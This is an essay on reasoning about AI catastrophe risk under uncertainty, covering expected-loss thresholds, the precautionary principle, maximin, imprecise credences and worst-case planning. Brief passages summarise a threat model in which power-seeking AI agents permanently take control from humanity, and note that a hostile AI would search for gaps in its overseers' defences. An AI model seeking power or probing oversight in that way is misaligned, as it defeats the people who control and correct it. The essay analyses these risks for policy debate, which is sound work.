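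A high false alarm ratio doesn't prove that forecasters have set the right threshold, since they could be warning too often. But reducing false alarms can also mean missing more tornadoes. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, forecasters seem to have demanded stronger evidence before issuing a warning. Bewley and colleagues report that forecasters issued fewer warnings, more tornadoes arrived without one, and people had less time to protect themselves. The National Weather Service had described the same trade-off in 2005, when it missed its false alarm target. It explained that detecting more tornadoes meant more false alarms, and that surveys of emergency managers and the media had found these "tolerable" in exchange for earlier and more accurate warnings.

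False alarms also make people less likely to respond to later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher recent false alarm ratios. That effect belongs in *C*, and people who warn about AI should count it too, since their audience can also tire of warnings.

### Chappell's argument from 1 percent

The researcher starts from 10 percent, but some people think a much lower figure is enough. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, offers what he calls an ultra-minimal argument for worrying about AI. It has four premises:

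1. Humanity will build artificial superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing in principle rules it out, and we shouldn't assume that society will prevent it. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and we should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humans could gradually lose their power over events.
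4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction. They call for urgent investigation and spending on precautions, and a 1 percent chance of such a technology within a decade is enough to count.

He concludes that AI risk meets this standard, but leaves open which measures to take, because he is addressing people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all.

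The 1 percent in this argument is the chance that superintelligence arrives, so the chance of extinction is lower. If superintelligence had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a 1 percent chance of its arrival would mean a 0.2 percent risk of extinction from superintelligence. That risk is more than enough to justify research, which costs almost nothing compared with *L*, but it may not justify a long slowdown.

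A commenter called fergusq, an AI researcher, disputed the probability. He thought the chance of superintelligence in any given decade was far below 1 percent, and that language models lacked abilities it would need, such as noticing what they can't do and efficiently learning to do it. He argued that early excitement proves little, since Ada Lovelace was already cautioning against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, a century before the first general-purpose digital computer. Chappell replied that giving something a chance above 1 percent is very different from predicting it, and that Lovelace could reasonably have given rapid progress a small chance while being about 99 percent sure that it would soon stall. Fergusq accepted this about Lovelace but not about superintelligence, which he thought needed some entirely different technology. Since he wrote in January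 2026, AI has advanced fast enough for the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward, and a figure far below 1 percent is now harder to defend.

Other commenters gave their own figures. David Mathers started from a 25 percent chance of AGI within a century, spread it evenly to get 2.5 percent a decade, and cut that by a factor of five for the coming decade. He thought the resulting 0.5 percent was still worth worrying about. Vasco Grilo put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. He favoured some precautions but saw no urgent need for more.

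Yarrow Bouchard complained that nobody can test such probabilities, since people who had said 0.002, 2 or 60 percent could all think themselves right after a decade without AGI. This is only partly true. Such a decade would favour 2 percent over 60 percent by about 2.5 to 1, but it would barely distinguish 2 percent from 0.002 percent. The probability needed to justify a cheap precaution may well lie between those last two figures.

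Fergusq also rejected the conclusion, and would have done so even if the probability were 1 percent. He pointed out that others already work on the problem, and argued that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist and that regulators wouldn't know what to restrict short of banning AI research. These objections are about *p*₀ − *p*₁, the amount by which a precaution lowers the risk. Chappell's premises don't include this amount, and he said he didn't know enough about AI safety research to comment. His argument still supports investigation, because that is how people would find out whether anything helps, but an expensive measure would need separate support. Mathers thought society should spend something on the risk, but he was unsure whether AI safety was the best use of charitable money and gave his own to animal welfare.

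### Precautions that are dangerous themselves

A precaution can also create new risks. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) gives the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A government might have good evidence that this would make a climate catastrophe less likely, but also suspect that such a new technology would make some unforeseen disaster more likely. It would have to weigh these two effects against each other, perhaps without exact figures for either.

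Slowing AI raises the same problem. A slowdown in one country could let a more careless developer elsewhere take the lead, and attempts to enforce a worldwide slowdown could start a war. The researcher's 2 percent covers only the chance that AI kills everyone, so it leaves out the risk of war. If war and similar dangers added the equivalent of a 3 percent chance of losing *L*, a slowdown would be worth 5 percent of *L* instead of 8, and if they added 8 percent, it would be worth nothing.

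### Vast losses and tiny probabilities

The threshold *C*/*L* approaches zero as *L* grows, so a large enough loss seems to justify almost any precaution at almost any probability. Whether that should worry the researcher depends on how small the probability is. The table again covers only people now alive, and its figures are based on the assumption that a slowdown removes four-fifths of the risk.

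| Risk without a slowdown | Expected lives saved by a slowdown |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 640 million |
| 1 percent | 64 million |
| One in ten million (Grilo's figure) | 640 |
| One in a billion | About 6 |

At a probability of 10 percent, even a very expensive slowdown can be worthwhile. At 1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is about the number of people who die in a year. That would justify a great deal of spending, but probably not delaying important medicines by a decade. People already take precautions against smaller risks, such as installing smoke alarms even though far fewer than 1 percent of homes catch fire in a typical year.

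If the probability is one in a billion, a few pedestrian crossings might save as many lives as a slowdown. Someone who still wanted a slowdown would need a much larger *L*, for instance one that includes everyone who might live in the future. If that is a billion billion people, the expected saving rises to 800 million lives.

This is the reasoning behind a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will kill a vast number of people by magic. You don't believe him, but however unlikely you think his threat is, he can name a number of victims large enough to make handing over the wallet seem the better choice. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of a large enough outcome outweigh any modest certainty. The rule behind the action threshold is fanatical if *L* has no upper limit.

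Chappell is inclined to answer the mugger by lowering his credence in a threat in proportion to its stakes, so that he considers a threat to a thousand times as many people at most a thousandth as likely. He finds the enormous stakes in preventing extinction much more credible than the mugger's. The researcher doesn't need to settle whether he is right, because the 640 million people she counts are all alive today.

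Another response is to ignore any risk below some cut-off, called a *de minimis* level. Suppose a regulator ignores any chance of catastrophe below one in 1,000. Ten companies each propose a project with an independent chance of one in 2,000, and the regulator approves them all. It has accepted a combined risk of about one in 200, which it would have refused if the companies had applied together. Stefánsson proves that, under some fairly weak conditions, rules with a cut-off lead to conflicts of this kind, where judging policies separately gives a different result from judging them together. To avoid them, the regulator would have to evaluate every policy it will ever consider at once, which is impossible.

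The regulator might instead decide to ignore small differences in risk. Suppose it disregards any difference below one percentage point and has to choose between policies with risks of 2, 2.6 and 3.2 percent, each more profitable than the last. It prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because each is more profitable and the added risk is too small to count. But it prefers the first to the third, because 1.2 points is too much extra risk, so its preferences are circular. Stefánsson shows that this problem is also general, though he allows that defenders of such rules might keep the rule and give up his conditions for rational choice. Counting every risk at its full size avoids both problems but leaves the regulator exposed to the mugger.

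Another question is which probability to compare with the cut-off. Suppose scientists estimate that a substance has a one in a million chance of causing cancer, but are only 50 percent sure that the estimate is right. Carter and Peterson point out that multiplying the two figures gives one in two million, as though doubt about the estimate made the substance safer. Steglich-Petersen would instead calculate the probability that the substance is *safe*. Multiplying 99.9999 percent by 50 percent gives about 50 percent, so doubt now counts against the substance. He defends this choice by arguing that the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the substance. Carter and Peterson answer that the burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, not how to combine the probabilities.

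They are right about that, but both calculations omit how dangerous the substance would be if the estimate were wrong. The first puts that risk at zero, and the second puts it at 100%. If the risk in that case is one in 1,000, the overall risk is 0.5 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.5 × 1/1,000, or about one in 2,000.

The same calculation makes very low estimates of AI risk hard to defend. Suppose someone calculates a risk of one in a billion, but allows a 1 percent chance that her reasoning is mistaken, in which case the risk is 1 percent. Her overall credence should then be about one in 10,000. To keep it at Grilo's one in ten million, still assuming a 1 percent risk if she is mistaken, she would need to put the chance of a mistake below one in 100,000, and few people reason that reliably about a new technology. The mugger could also argue that you might be wrong about magic, but his only evidence is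 his word, whereas many of the people who build AI put its risk well above 1 percent.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't think such people's figures deserve that much weight. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they describe three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate from an asteroid's orbit whether it might hit the Earth. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters have only their own judgement. A good record on other questions doesn't show that this judgement is reliable, because a forecaster who says 1 percent about events that really happen one time in a million will hardly ever look wrong.

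Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that stating an expert's hunch as a percentage doesn't make it such a reason. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

One reply is that a government can't avoid taking a view of the probability. If it declines a precaution because of the cost, it is acting as if the risk were below the threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accuses Tyler Cowen of a cruder version of this mistake, the argument that AI will be fine because we have no idea how it will turn out. Narayanan and Kapoor never claim that AI is safe. But a government that adopts only policies that would be worthwhile at negligible risk will reject every precaution whose value depends on the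 risk being real. In practice, it is also guessing at the probability, by setting *p*₀ close to zero.

Rough estimates are also good enough for some decisions. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with strong forecasting records. Suppose again that a precaution removes four-fifths of the risk. If it costs 0.1 percent of *L*, the threshold is 0.125 percent and both groups should support it. If it costs 1 percent of *L*, only the AI experts should support it, and if it costs 5 percent, neither group should.

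Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore weak against measures that sacrifice little, such as research or the tools that the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories asked for, and much stronger against a slowdown, which would sacrifice much more. The researcher wants the slowdown, so she should give the public the reasoning behind her 10 percent. Accepting a bet would not provide that reasoning. It could show at most that she believes the figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that even sincere figures can be unreliable.

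## Reasoning from the worst case without expecting it

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can give a trustworthy probability of AI catastrophe, people still have to decide what to do about it. Decision theorists have proposed rules that need no probabilities. Someone who follows one may go to great lengths to avoid an outcome they don't expect, and listeners can easily mistake these precautions for a prediction that it will happen.

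### The maximin rule

The best-known of these rules, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates it with a case like this, where higher numbers are better.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin favours A, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If scenario 1 is 99 percent likely, A is worth 6.99 on average and B is worth 14.9, so choosing A would be absurd. A related rule, minimax regret, handles this case better. It compares each outcome with the best available in the same scenario and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. A can fall short by 8 and B by only 1, so minimax regret favours B.

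Maximin also gives the researcher no reason to prefer a slowdown. She thinks a slowdown would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 2, but maximin ignores probabilities, and extinction is the worst outcome either way. To defend the slowdown with maximin, she would have to argue that extinction after a slowdown is too far-fetched to count, which is hard to reconcile with her own estimate of 2 percent.

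### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable in some cases. Adapting John Rawls, he required that:

1. nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or any such knowledge is extremely insecure;
2. the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
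4. the outcomes considered are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. Whether AI risk meets the conditions depends on whom one asks.

People who distrust the published probabilities should accept that AI meets the first condition. If the researcher trusts her 10 percent, she should not accept this, and she doesn't need maximin because she can calculate expected losses. Many forecasters fall in between. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith assigned "rough subjective credences" to six premises and arrived at about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, an estimate he raised about a year after publishing it.

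People disagree more about the condition on gains. An optimist who expects AI to end death cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum, while someone content with a world without superintelligence may not. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition as covering outcomes so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Many people would say extinction is such an outcome, although they accept small risks of their own death for modest benefits whenever they drive.

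Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is unacceptable, but a precaution also has to guarantee an acceptable outcome, which a slowdown that ended in nuclear war would not do. As for realism, Carlsmith's premises describe a route to catastrophe in which companies can build powerful AI agents, have strong incentives to do so, and find safe ones much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. Some of the dangerous ones then seek power, and humanity permanently loses control. A critic can think his 5 percent estimate is worthless and still find each step possible. Critics who call such stories unfalsifiable dispute their realism as well as the estimate.

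Gardiner's conditions therefore support modest preparations better than a long slowdown, because such preparations give up few of the gains that people disagree about. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's account captures common intuitions about precaution, and offers a handful of practices from navigation as a better guide.

### The precautionary principle as a rule for action

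Governments and campaigners usually express such reasoning as a precautionary principle. Its best-known versions concern what to do, though some philosophers treat it as a rule about what to believe. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, states that when there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, goes further by calling for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

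Applied to AI, the Rio wording would stop a company from using scientific disagreement as an excuse to skip a cheap safety test. Under the Wingspread wording, the company might have to show that a system was safe before building it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Racing ahead with AI threatens catastrophe, but enforcing a slowdown could start a war, so a rule against any policy that poses a serious threat would forbid both.

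The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a version that avoids this. It forbids using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, and it has a rule that links a harm, the evidence for it and a remedy. The remedy must also be proportionate, meaning that it is no worse than the harm it is meant to prevent and has side effects as small as possible. A defender of a slowdown would have to judge the danger of war by the same standard of evidence as the danger from AI. If enforcing a worldwide ban looked as likely to end in catastrophe as building AI did, Steel's version would not support the ban, though it might support something milder.

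Almost all defenders of the principle also require a threat to be a realistic possibility, which the philosopher Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". On one common view, a terrible enough harm can justify precautions on weak evidence, but only if the threat meets a minimum standard of plausibility. Fears that 5G phone networks will cause mass illness don't meet that standard, however terrible the illness would be, because they lack a credible scientific basis. The philosopher David Resnik judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power, and thinks a threat can be plausible even if it is almost certain not to happen. Someone who accepts his view could call for precautions against a threat they would bet heavily against.

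### Peterson's impossibility result

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle, as a rule for choosing between actions, contradicts other reasonable rules. Suppose two options each carry a non-negligible chance of an equally bad disaster, and the disaster is sufficiently more likely under one than the other. Even a weak precautionary rule requires choosing the safer option. But most people also think we can trade off disasters against ordinary benefits to some extent. Peterson proved that a precise version of this idea, together with two standard assumptions about preferences, is inconsistent with the precautionary rule.

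Suppose a fast AI policy carries a 5 percent risk of disaster and a slow one carries 2 percent. If a difference of three percentage points is large enough to trigger the precautionary rule, the rule forbids the fast policy no matter what else it offers, so anyone who would accept that policy if it also cured every cancer is not following the rule.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replied that defenders of precaution can reject the trade-offs because they single out disasters as harms that ordinary benefits can't make up for. He added that Peterson assumes people can list the possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when they can't. For example, when chlorofluorocarbons came into use, nobody had identified the destruction of the ozone layer as a possible outcome.

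Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) then showed that the conflict arises even under much weaker assumptions. People need not be able to compare every pair of outcomes or say which of any two events is more likely. A contradiction follows if, in even one pair of options the rule covers, the markedly more dangerous one is acceptable. Keeping the rule would mean refusing every such trade, which few people would do. Stewart suggests considering trade-offs first, then using precaution to choose between the options that remain. This method works for people who have a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

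### Declining to give a number

Suppose the researcher has a colleague who puts the risk of catastrophe without a slowdown somewhere between 1 and 30 percent and refuses to be more exact. This imprecise credence need not be evasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first requires one below one third and the second requires one above it. The choices make sense if people prefer bets whose odds they know.

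The sceptic now lets the colleague either buy or sell, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if a catastrophe happens. The buyer gets the 10p back if there is a slowdown. The table compares this bet with a precaution that costs 0.5 percent of *L* (the loss in a catastrophe) and removes four-fifths of the risk. It leaves out the problem of collecting winnings after extinction.

| | If the risk is 1 percent | If the risk is 30 percent |
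|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket at 10p | Lose 9p on average | Gain 20p on average |
| Sell the ticket at 10p | Gain 9p on average | Lose 20p on average |
| Take the precaution | Gain 0.3 percent of *L* | Gain 23.5 percent of *L* |

The precaution is worthwhile at every probability in her range, but each side of the bet is a bad deal at some probability in that range. So she can consistently take the precaution and refuse both sides of the bet.

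With a costlier precaution, the best choice is no longer the same across her whole range. If a slowdown costs 5 percent of *L*, it is worthwhile at 30 percent but not at 1 percent. Following Stewart's method, she would first discard any option that isn't best at any probability in her range, which here leaves both options. She would then compare their worst expected losses. These are 30 percent of *L* without a slowdown and 11 percent with one (6 percent from the remaining risk and 5 percent in cost), so she should favour the slowdown. If it cost 25 percent of *L*, she would discard it at the first step, because even at 30 percent it would cost more than it saved. Unlike maximin, this method can reject a precaution because it costs too much.

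One of critics' two reasons for insisting on a single number is the Dutch book argument, in which someone whose betting prices break the laws of probability can be sold a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that this argument assumes people will always take one side of a bet or the other. People who refuse to bet on an event because the evidence is against it should be happy to bet the other way. But if they refuse because there is hardly any evidence, they have no reason to take either side, and they can't lose money on bets they refuse.

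The other reason is that any choice seems to reveal a preference. On this view, someone who refuses either to buy or to sell the bet at 10p must be indifferent between the two, so her credence is 10 percent. But a person with a credence of exactly 10 percent would buy at 9p or sell at 11p, and the colleague would still refuse. If the sceptic forced her to choose, her choice would not reveal much. Bradley notes that if people could bet only at prices of 0 or 1, their choices would make them look certain of everything.

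Elga (2010) gives a better argument for exact numbers in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. He imagines two bets, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5, so refusing both is irrational. Yet many accounts of imprecise credence allow someone whose credence in rain runs from 10 to 80 percent to refuse both. Other philosophers have since found rules for imprecise credences that forbid this, as Elga acknowledged in an erratum. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

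Elga's argument doesn't apply to the sceptic's offer, because buying and selling the same ticket at 10p gains the colleague nothing. If the sceptic would sell her the ticket at 5p and buy it back at 15p, she would be guaranteed a 10p profit, and refusing both offers would be foolish.

Her range also implies that she should gladly sell the ticket at 40p. If she won't, the sceptic can reasonably doubt that 30 percent is her upper limit. She could avoid all such tests by widening her range to 0 to 100 percent, but then she couldn't learn anything by the standard method of updating on evidence.

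### The one percent doctrine

A speaker with an exact credence can also be more cautious than expected losses would justify. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people may give worse outcomes extra weight, as long as they don't ignore the better ones. In one of her examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the best outcome. If the researcher did this, her 90 percent chance of survival would count as 81 percent, leaving a weight of 19 percent on extinction, or about 4 percent with a slowdown. She would then value a slowdown at up to 15 percent of *L* instead of 8, though her credence in extinction would still be 10 percent. Anyone inferring her credence from the policies she supported would guess too high.

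In November 2001, US vice-president Dick Cheney was considering whether Pakistani scientists were helping Al Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon. Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) quotes him as saying that if there was a 1 percent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response", and adding that it was "not about our analysis".

Cheney could have meant every word and still refused an even-money bet that the scientists were helping Al Qaeda, because he was not claiming that they were. But treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty is a poor rule for deciding how to respond. At a probability of 1 percent, a precaution that removes four-fifths of a risk is worth up to 0.8 percent of the potential loss. If the threat were certain, the same precaution would be worth up to 80 percent. Cheney's rule and a comparison of expected losses both favor a precaution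 that costs less than 0.8 percent of the loss, such as questioning the scientists. If the precaution costs between 0.8 and 80 percent, as a war might, Cheney's rule favors it even though it costs more than it is worth.

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) objects that reasoning from the worst case considers only half of the costs and benefits, and that it wrongly expects anyone who proposes an action to prove that a nightmare is impossible. It can also support either side of any argument: if America didn't invade Iraq, Saddam Hussein might use nuclear weapons, if he had them, and if it did, the whole region might descend into violence. He also thinks it rewards ignorance, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine. Schneier still takes unlikely disasters seriously. In a 2015 talk, *Security in an Age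 of Catastrophic Risk*, he described extremely improbable but extremely damaging attacks as a growing problem, and recommended agility and resilience against them.

His criticisms are fair to Cheney but mostly don't apply to the researcher, who considers the harms of a slowdown and weights catastrophe by its probability. The complaint about ignorance is more of a problem for her colleague, whose support for a slowdown despite its harms depends on the top of her range. A vivid imagination could easily raise that from 5 percent to 30, so she owes her audience evidence for the upper figure.

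### Worst cases in AI safety research

People who work on AI safety often assume that things will go as badly as possible. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2021 post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that they do so for several reasons and often confuse them. Only some of those reasons involve expecting the worst.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Does the speaker expect it? |
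|---|---|
| An opponent is looking for the weak point | Yes |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | Yes |
| A solution to the hardest case will work in easier ones | Not necessarily |
| Effort makes most difference in worlds worse than expected | No |
| Many unlikely failures each need preventing | Not any particular one |
| People's plans are usually too optimistic | More than they otherwise would |

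Shlegeris had recently confused the first two himself. A hostile AI would search for any gap in its overseers' defences, so closing most of the gaps achieves little. The training process that produces an AI is not hostile, so if half of the systems it might produce were safe, people would have a 50 percent chance of getting a safe one. The existence of dangerous systems among the possibilities would not by itself make disaster likely.

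Cryptographers illustrate the third reason. They design codes on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know that usually nobody is listening, but a code that survives constant eavesdropping will also work without it. Similarly, AI safety researchers sometimes assume that they will have no tools for seeing inside a model.

The fourth reason depends on where effort matters most. Shlegeris suggests modelling humanity's chance of success as an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which rises fastest where the chance is 50 percent. On such a curve, a little extra progress raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much when the risk of doom is 50 percent as when it is 1 percent. A researcher who thinks doom unlikely should therefore concentrate on scenarios worse than she expects, while one who thinks it very likely should concentrate on better ones. This means a researcher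 who studies grim scenarios may be doing so because she thinks doom is unlikely.

The fifth reason is similar. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will get work labeling an AI's training data and sabotage the data, but he can imagine about a hundred equally plausible failures. If each had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent. Someone could sensibly bet against each failure individually and also bet that at least one will happen.

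### Telling a plan from a forecast

Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits in the post, reduces his list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to focus on the worlds where they do. A listener can find out which a speaker is doing by offering evidence that the bad outcome is unlikely. Someone making a forecast has to dispute the evidence or lower their estimate. A cryptographer who assumes an eavesdropper can agree that nobody is listening and still keep the assumption, because its purpose is to make the code stronger. Cheney, too, could have accepted that the chance was only 1 percent without changing his response. But a planner should be able to say what the assumption is for and at what point its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

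The test is harder to apply when the speaker leaves out the purpose. In August 2002 Cheney told veterans that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Whatever he privately thought, that sentence was about the analysis, and his listeners were entitled to take it as a statement of fact. The same applies when a safety researcher whose job is to plan for the worst case tells a television audience that AI will kill them.

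## Believing a danger and accepting it as a premise

A safety researcher who plans for hostile AI without expecting it is reasoning from a premise she doesn't believe. Philosophers use "acceptance" to mean taking a proposition as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. People act on what they accept as well as on what they believe, so a sceptic who watches her prepare for a catastrophe could still be wrong about what she would bet on.

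### The lawyer and the building project

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the example of a lawyer who accepts for professional purposes that his client is not guilty, although he doesn't believe it. The lawyer looks for other explanations of the evidence and builds his case on them. He can drop the premise over dinner with friends.

Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when the question comes up. He defined acceptance as a policy of including it among one's premises for deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whatever one feels. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, adopts the distinction but thinks belief also involves other dispositions, such as saying yes when asked, acting accordingly, and being surprised if the belief turns out false. He thinks acceptance involves nearly all of these, including surprise, and lacks only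 the feeling that the thing is true. That seems wrong about surprise, at least for a lawyer who accepts his client's innocence without believing in it, since he would hardly be surprised to learn that the client did it.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. In one of his examples, which appears in Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, a man planning a large building project has to decide whether to do all the work at once or in two stages. Each subcontractor can give him only a range of costs, so to be careful he assumes that every cost will be at the top of its range and works out whether he could still pay.

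Suppose a carpenter quotes £10,000 to £14,000, a plumber £6,000 to £9,000 and an electrician £4,000 to £7,000. The planner budgets for £30,000, the sum of the highest quotes. Bratman adds that the planner would reason differently if offered a bet on the actual total, with the prize going to the closer guess. With these quotes, the planner would probably guess about £25,000. If each cost has an independent one in ten chance of landing near the top of its range, the chance that all three do is one in 1,000. Refusing to bet on £30,000 would not make the planner's budget insincere.

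Bratman drew four contrasts between the two attitudes, which Lennertz (2022) quotes in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*.

| | Belief | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| What it responds to | Evidence that the thing is true | Practical reasons as well, such as the price of a mistake |
| Whether people can choose it | Not normally | Often |
| Whether it can reasonably vary with the context | No | Yes |
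| What it has to fit with | Everything else the person believes | The other premises in use in that context |

A person can't choose to accept just any premise. Lennertz points out that in most situations he couldn't accept that gravity doesn't apply to him, because he couldn't reason and act on that premise. He could still imagine it, so acceptance takes more than imagination. Bratman also distinguishes acceptance from supposition and pretence. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that a building will cost £30,000 needn't do anything about it, whereas the planner who accepts that figure arranges his finances accordingly.

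Other philosophers have used the idea for commitments that last much longer than a building project. Bas van Fraassen thinks a scientist can accept a theory without believing in the unobservable particles it describes, as long as she believes it is right about everything observable and commits to working with its concepts. Alston thinks a person who doesn't feel sure of Christian doctrines can accept them and build a full religious life on that acceptance.

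### Holding a belief back

Accepting something for a whole career is harder than accepting it for an afternoon. Soter explains why in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*. A belief normally guides reasoning and action without effort. To accept something else, a person has to notice when the belief is about to have its usual effects, block them, and reason from the accepted premise instead. Soter calls this gating. She compares it to keeping a straight face, which hides an emotion without removing it, and argues that both use the same mental mechanisms.

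In one of her examples, a friend who is usually late promises to be on time for lunch. Someone who accepts the promise despite the evidence arrives punctually, makes no other plans, and tries not to dwell on the friend's record. This is fairly easy because the premise matters for only one lunch. It is much harder for a father who believes his child has lied about something serious but decides to accept the child's word in general, because the belief could affect almost any dealing between them and he has to notice it and set it aside each time.

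On this account, acceptance takes continuing effort, and people will vary in how well they do it. Someone who is tired or busy with demanding work is likely to fall back on what they believe. Soter also expects long acceptance to change some people's beliefs unintentionally, because a person who acts on a premise for years will look for and find evidence they otherwise wouldn't have. AI safety researchers face this risk. One who spends ten years assuming that AI systems are hostile will have read about many failures and may have paid little attention to the systems that behaved well. If her estimate of the danger has risen, she should ask how much of the rise is due to her choice of reading.

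### Assumptions that protect people

Toxicologists routinely accept premises. When they set a safe limit on how much of a chemical people can take in, they often have only animal experiments to go on. They divide the exposure that seemed acceptable in animals by an uncertainty factor, usually 100. If rats tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people would be 0.5.

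The factor allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than rats, but it is not an estimate that they are 100 times as sensitive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing such precautionary defaults with judgements about a particular substance. A default fills a gap in knowledge, and regulators should replace it when they get adequate information. A toxicologist who used the default to set the limit at 0.5 milligrams could still willingly bet that someone who took 0.6 would come to no harm.

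AI companies have begun to use defaults of this kind. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The company said it had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, but could no longer rule this out. Its staff were treating the model as dangerous when protecting it and restricting its use. An employee who worked on those safeguards could have bet that the model was not dangerous without being inconsistent.

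### Whether precaution should change beliefs

Some philosophers want precaution to affect what officials believe, not only what they assume. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle fails as a rule for choosing actions, and a year later he proposed that it works better as a rule for belief. He thinks scientists may continue to aim at truth, but decision-makers who face risk or uncertainty should try to acquire beliefs that are likely to protect human health, and it matters less whether those beliefs are also likely to be true.

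He proposes, in part, that we should prefer false positives, where we wrongly find a danger, to false negatives, where we miss a real one. Most people would likewise rather have antivirus software that sometimes flags a harmless file than software that lets a virus through. But a user can quarantine a flagged file without believing it contains a virus.

*The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* (Elkin, 2021) sets out Peterson's rules for what officials should believe when experts disagree. Officials must believe what every expert believes, may believe what some experts believe, and must not believe what no expert believes. These rules are of little use on AI because some experts believe that superintelligence would kill everyone and others believe that it wouldn't, so officials could take either side. Elkin objects that officials who did so would entirely discount the other side's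 evidence, even though the rules were meant to take every expert seriously.

John Harris and Søren Holm objected more broadly in 2002 to letting precaution change how people weigh evidence. They argued that systematically discounting evidence on one side distorts people's picture of the world, which could do more harm than good. The distortion can be large. Suppose ten experts examine each new chemical, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly believing that a harmless one is dangerous. About 40 percent of the harmless chemicals will then have at least one expert who believes they are dangerous, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is roughly 0.40. An official who used Peterson's permission every time would have false beliefs about all of these, and might drive manufacturers towards substitutes that really are dangerous.

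Stephen John's defence is that regulators can reasonably use different standards of evidence from scientists because regulators aim to avoid harm. This is a good reason to act on weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone should change their estimate of how likely the harm is. Changing the estimate for this reason can lead people to count the same harm twice. Suppose a slowdown would cause a loss equal to 10 percent of *L*, the loss in a catastrophe, and the researcher's threshold for action is 12.5 percent. If she raised her estimate of the risk from 10 percent to 15 because extinction would be so terrible, she would now favour the slowdown, even though the threshold already accounts for how terrible extinction is.

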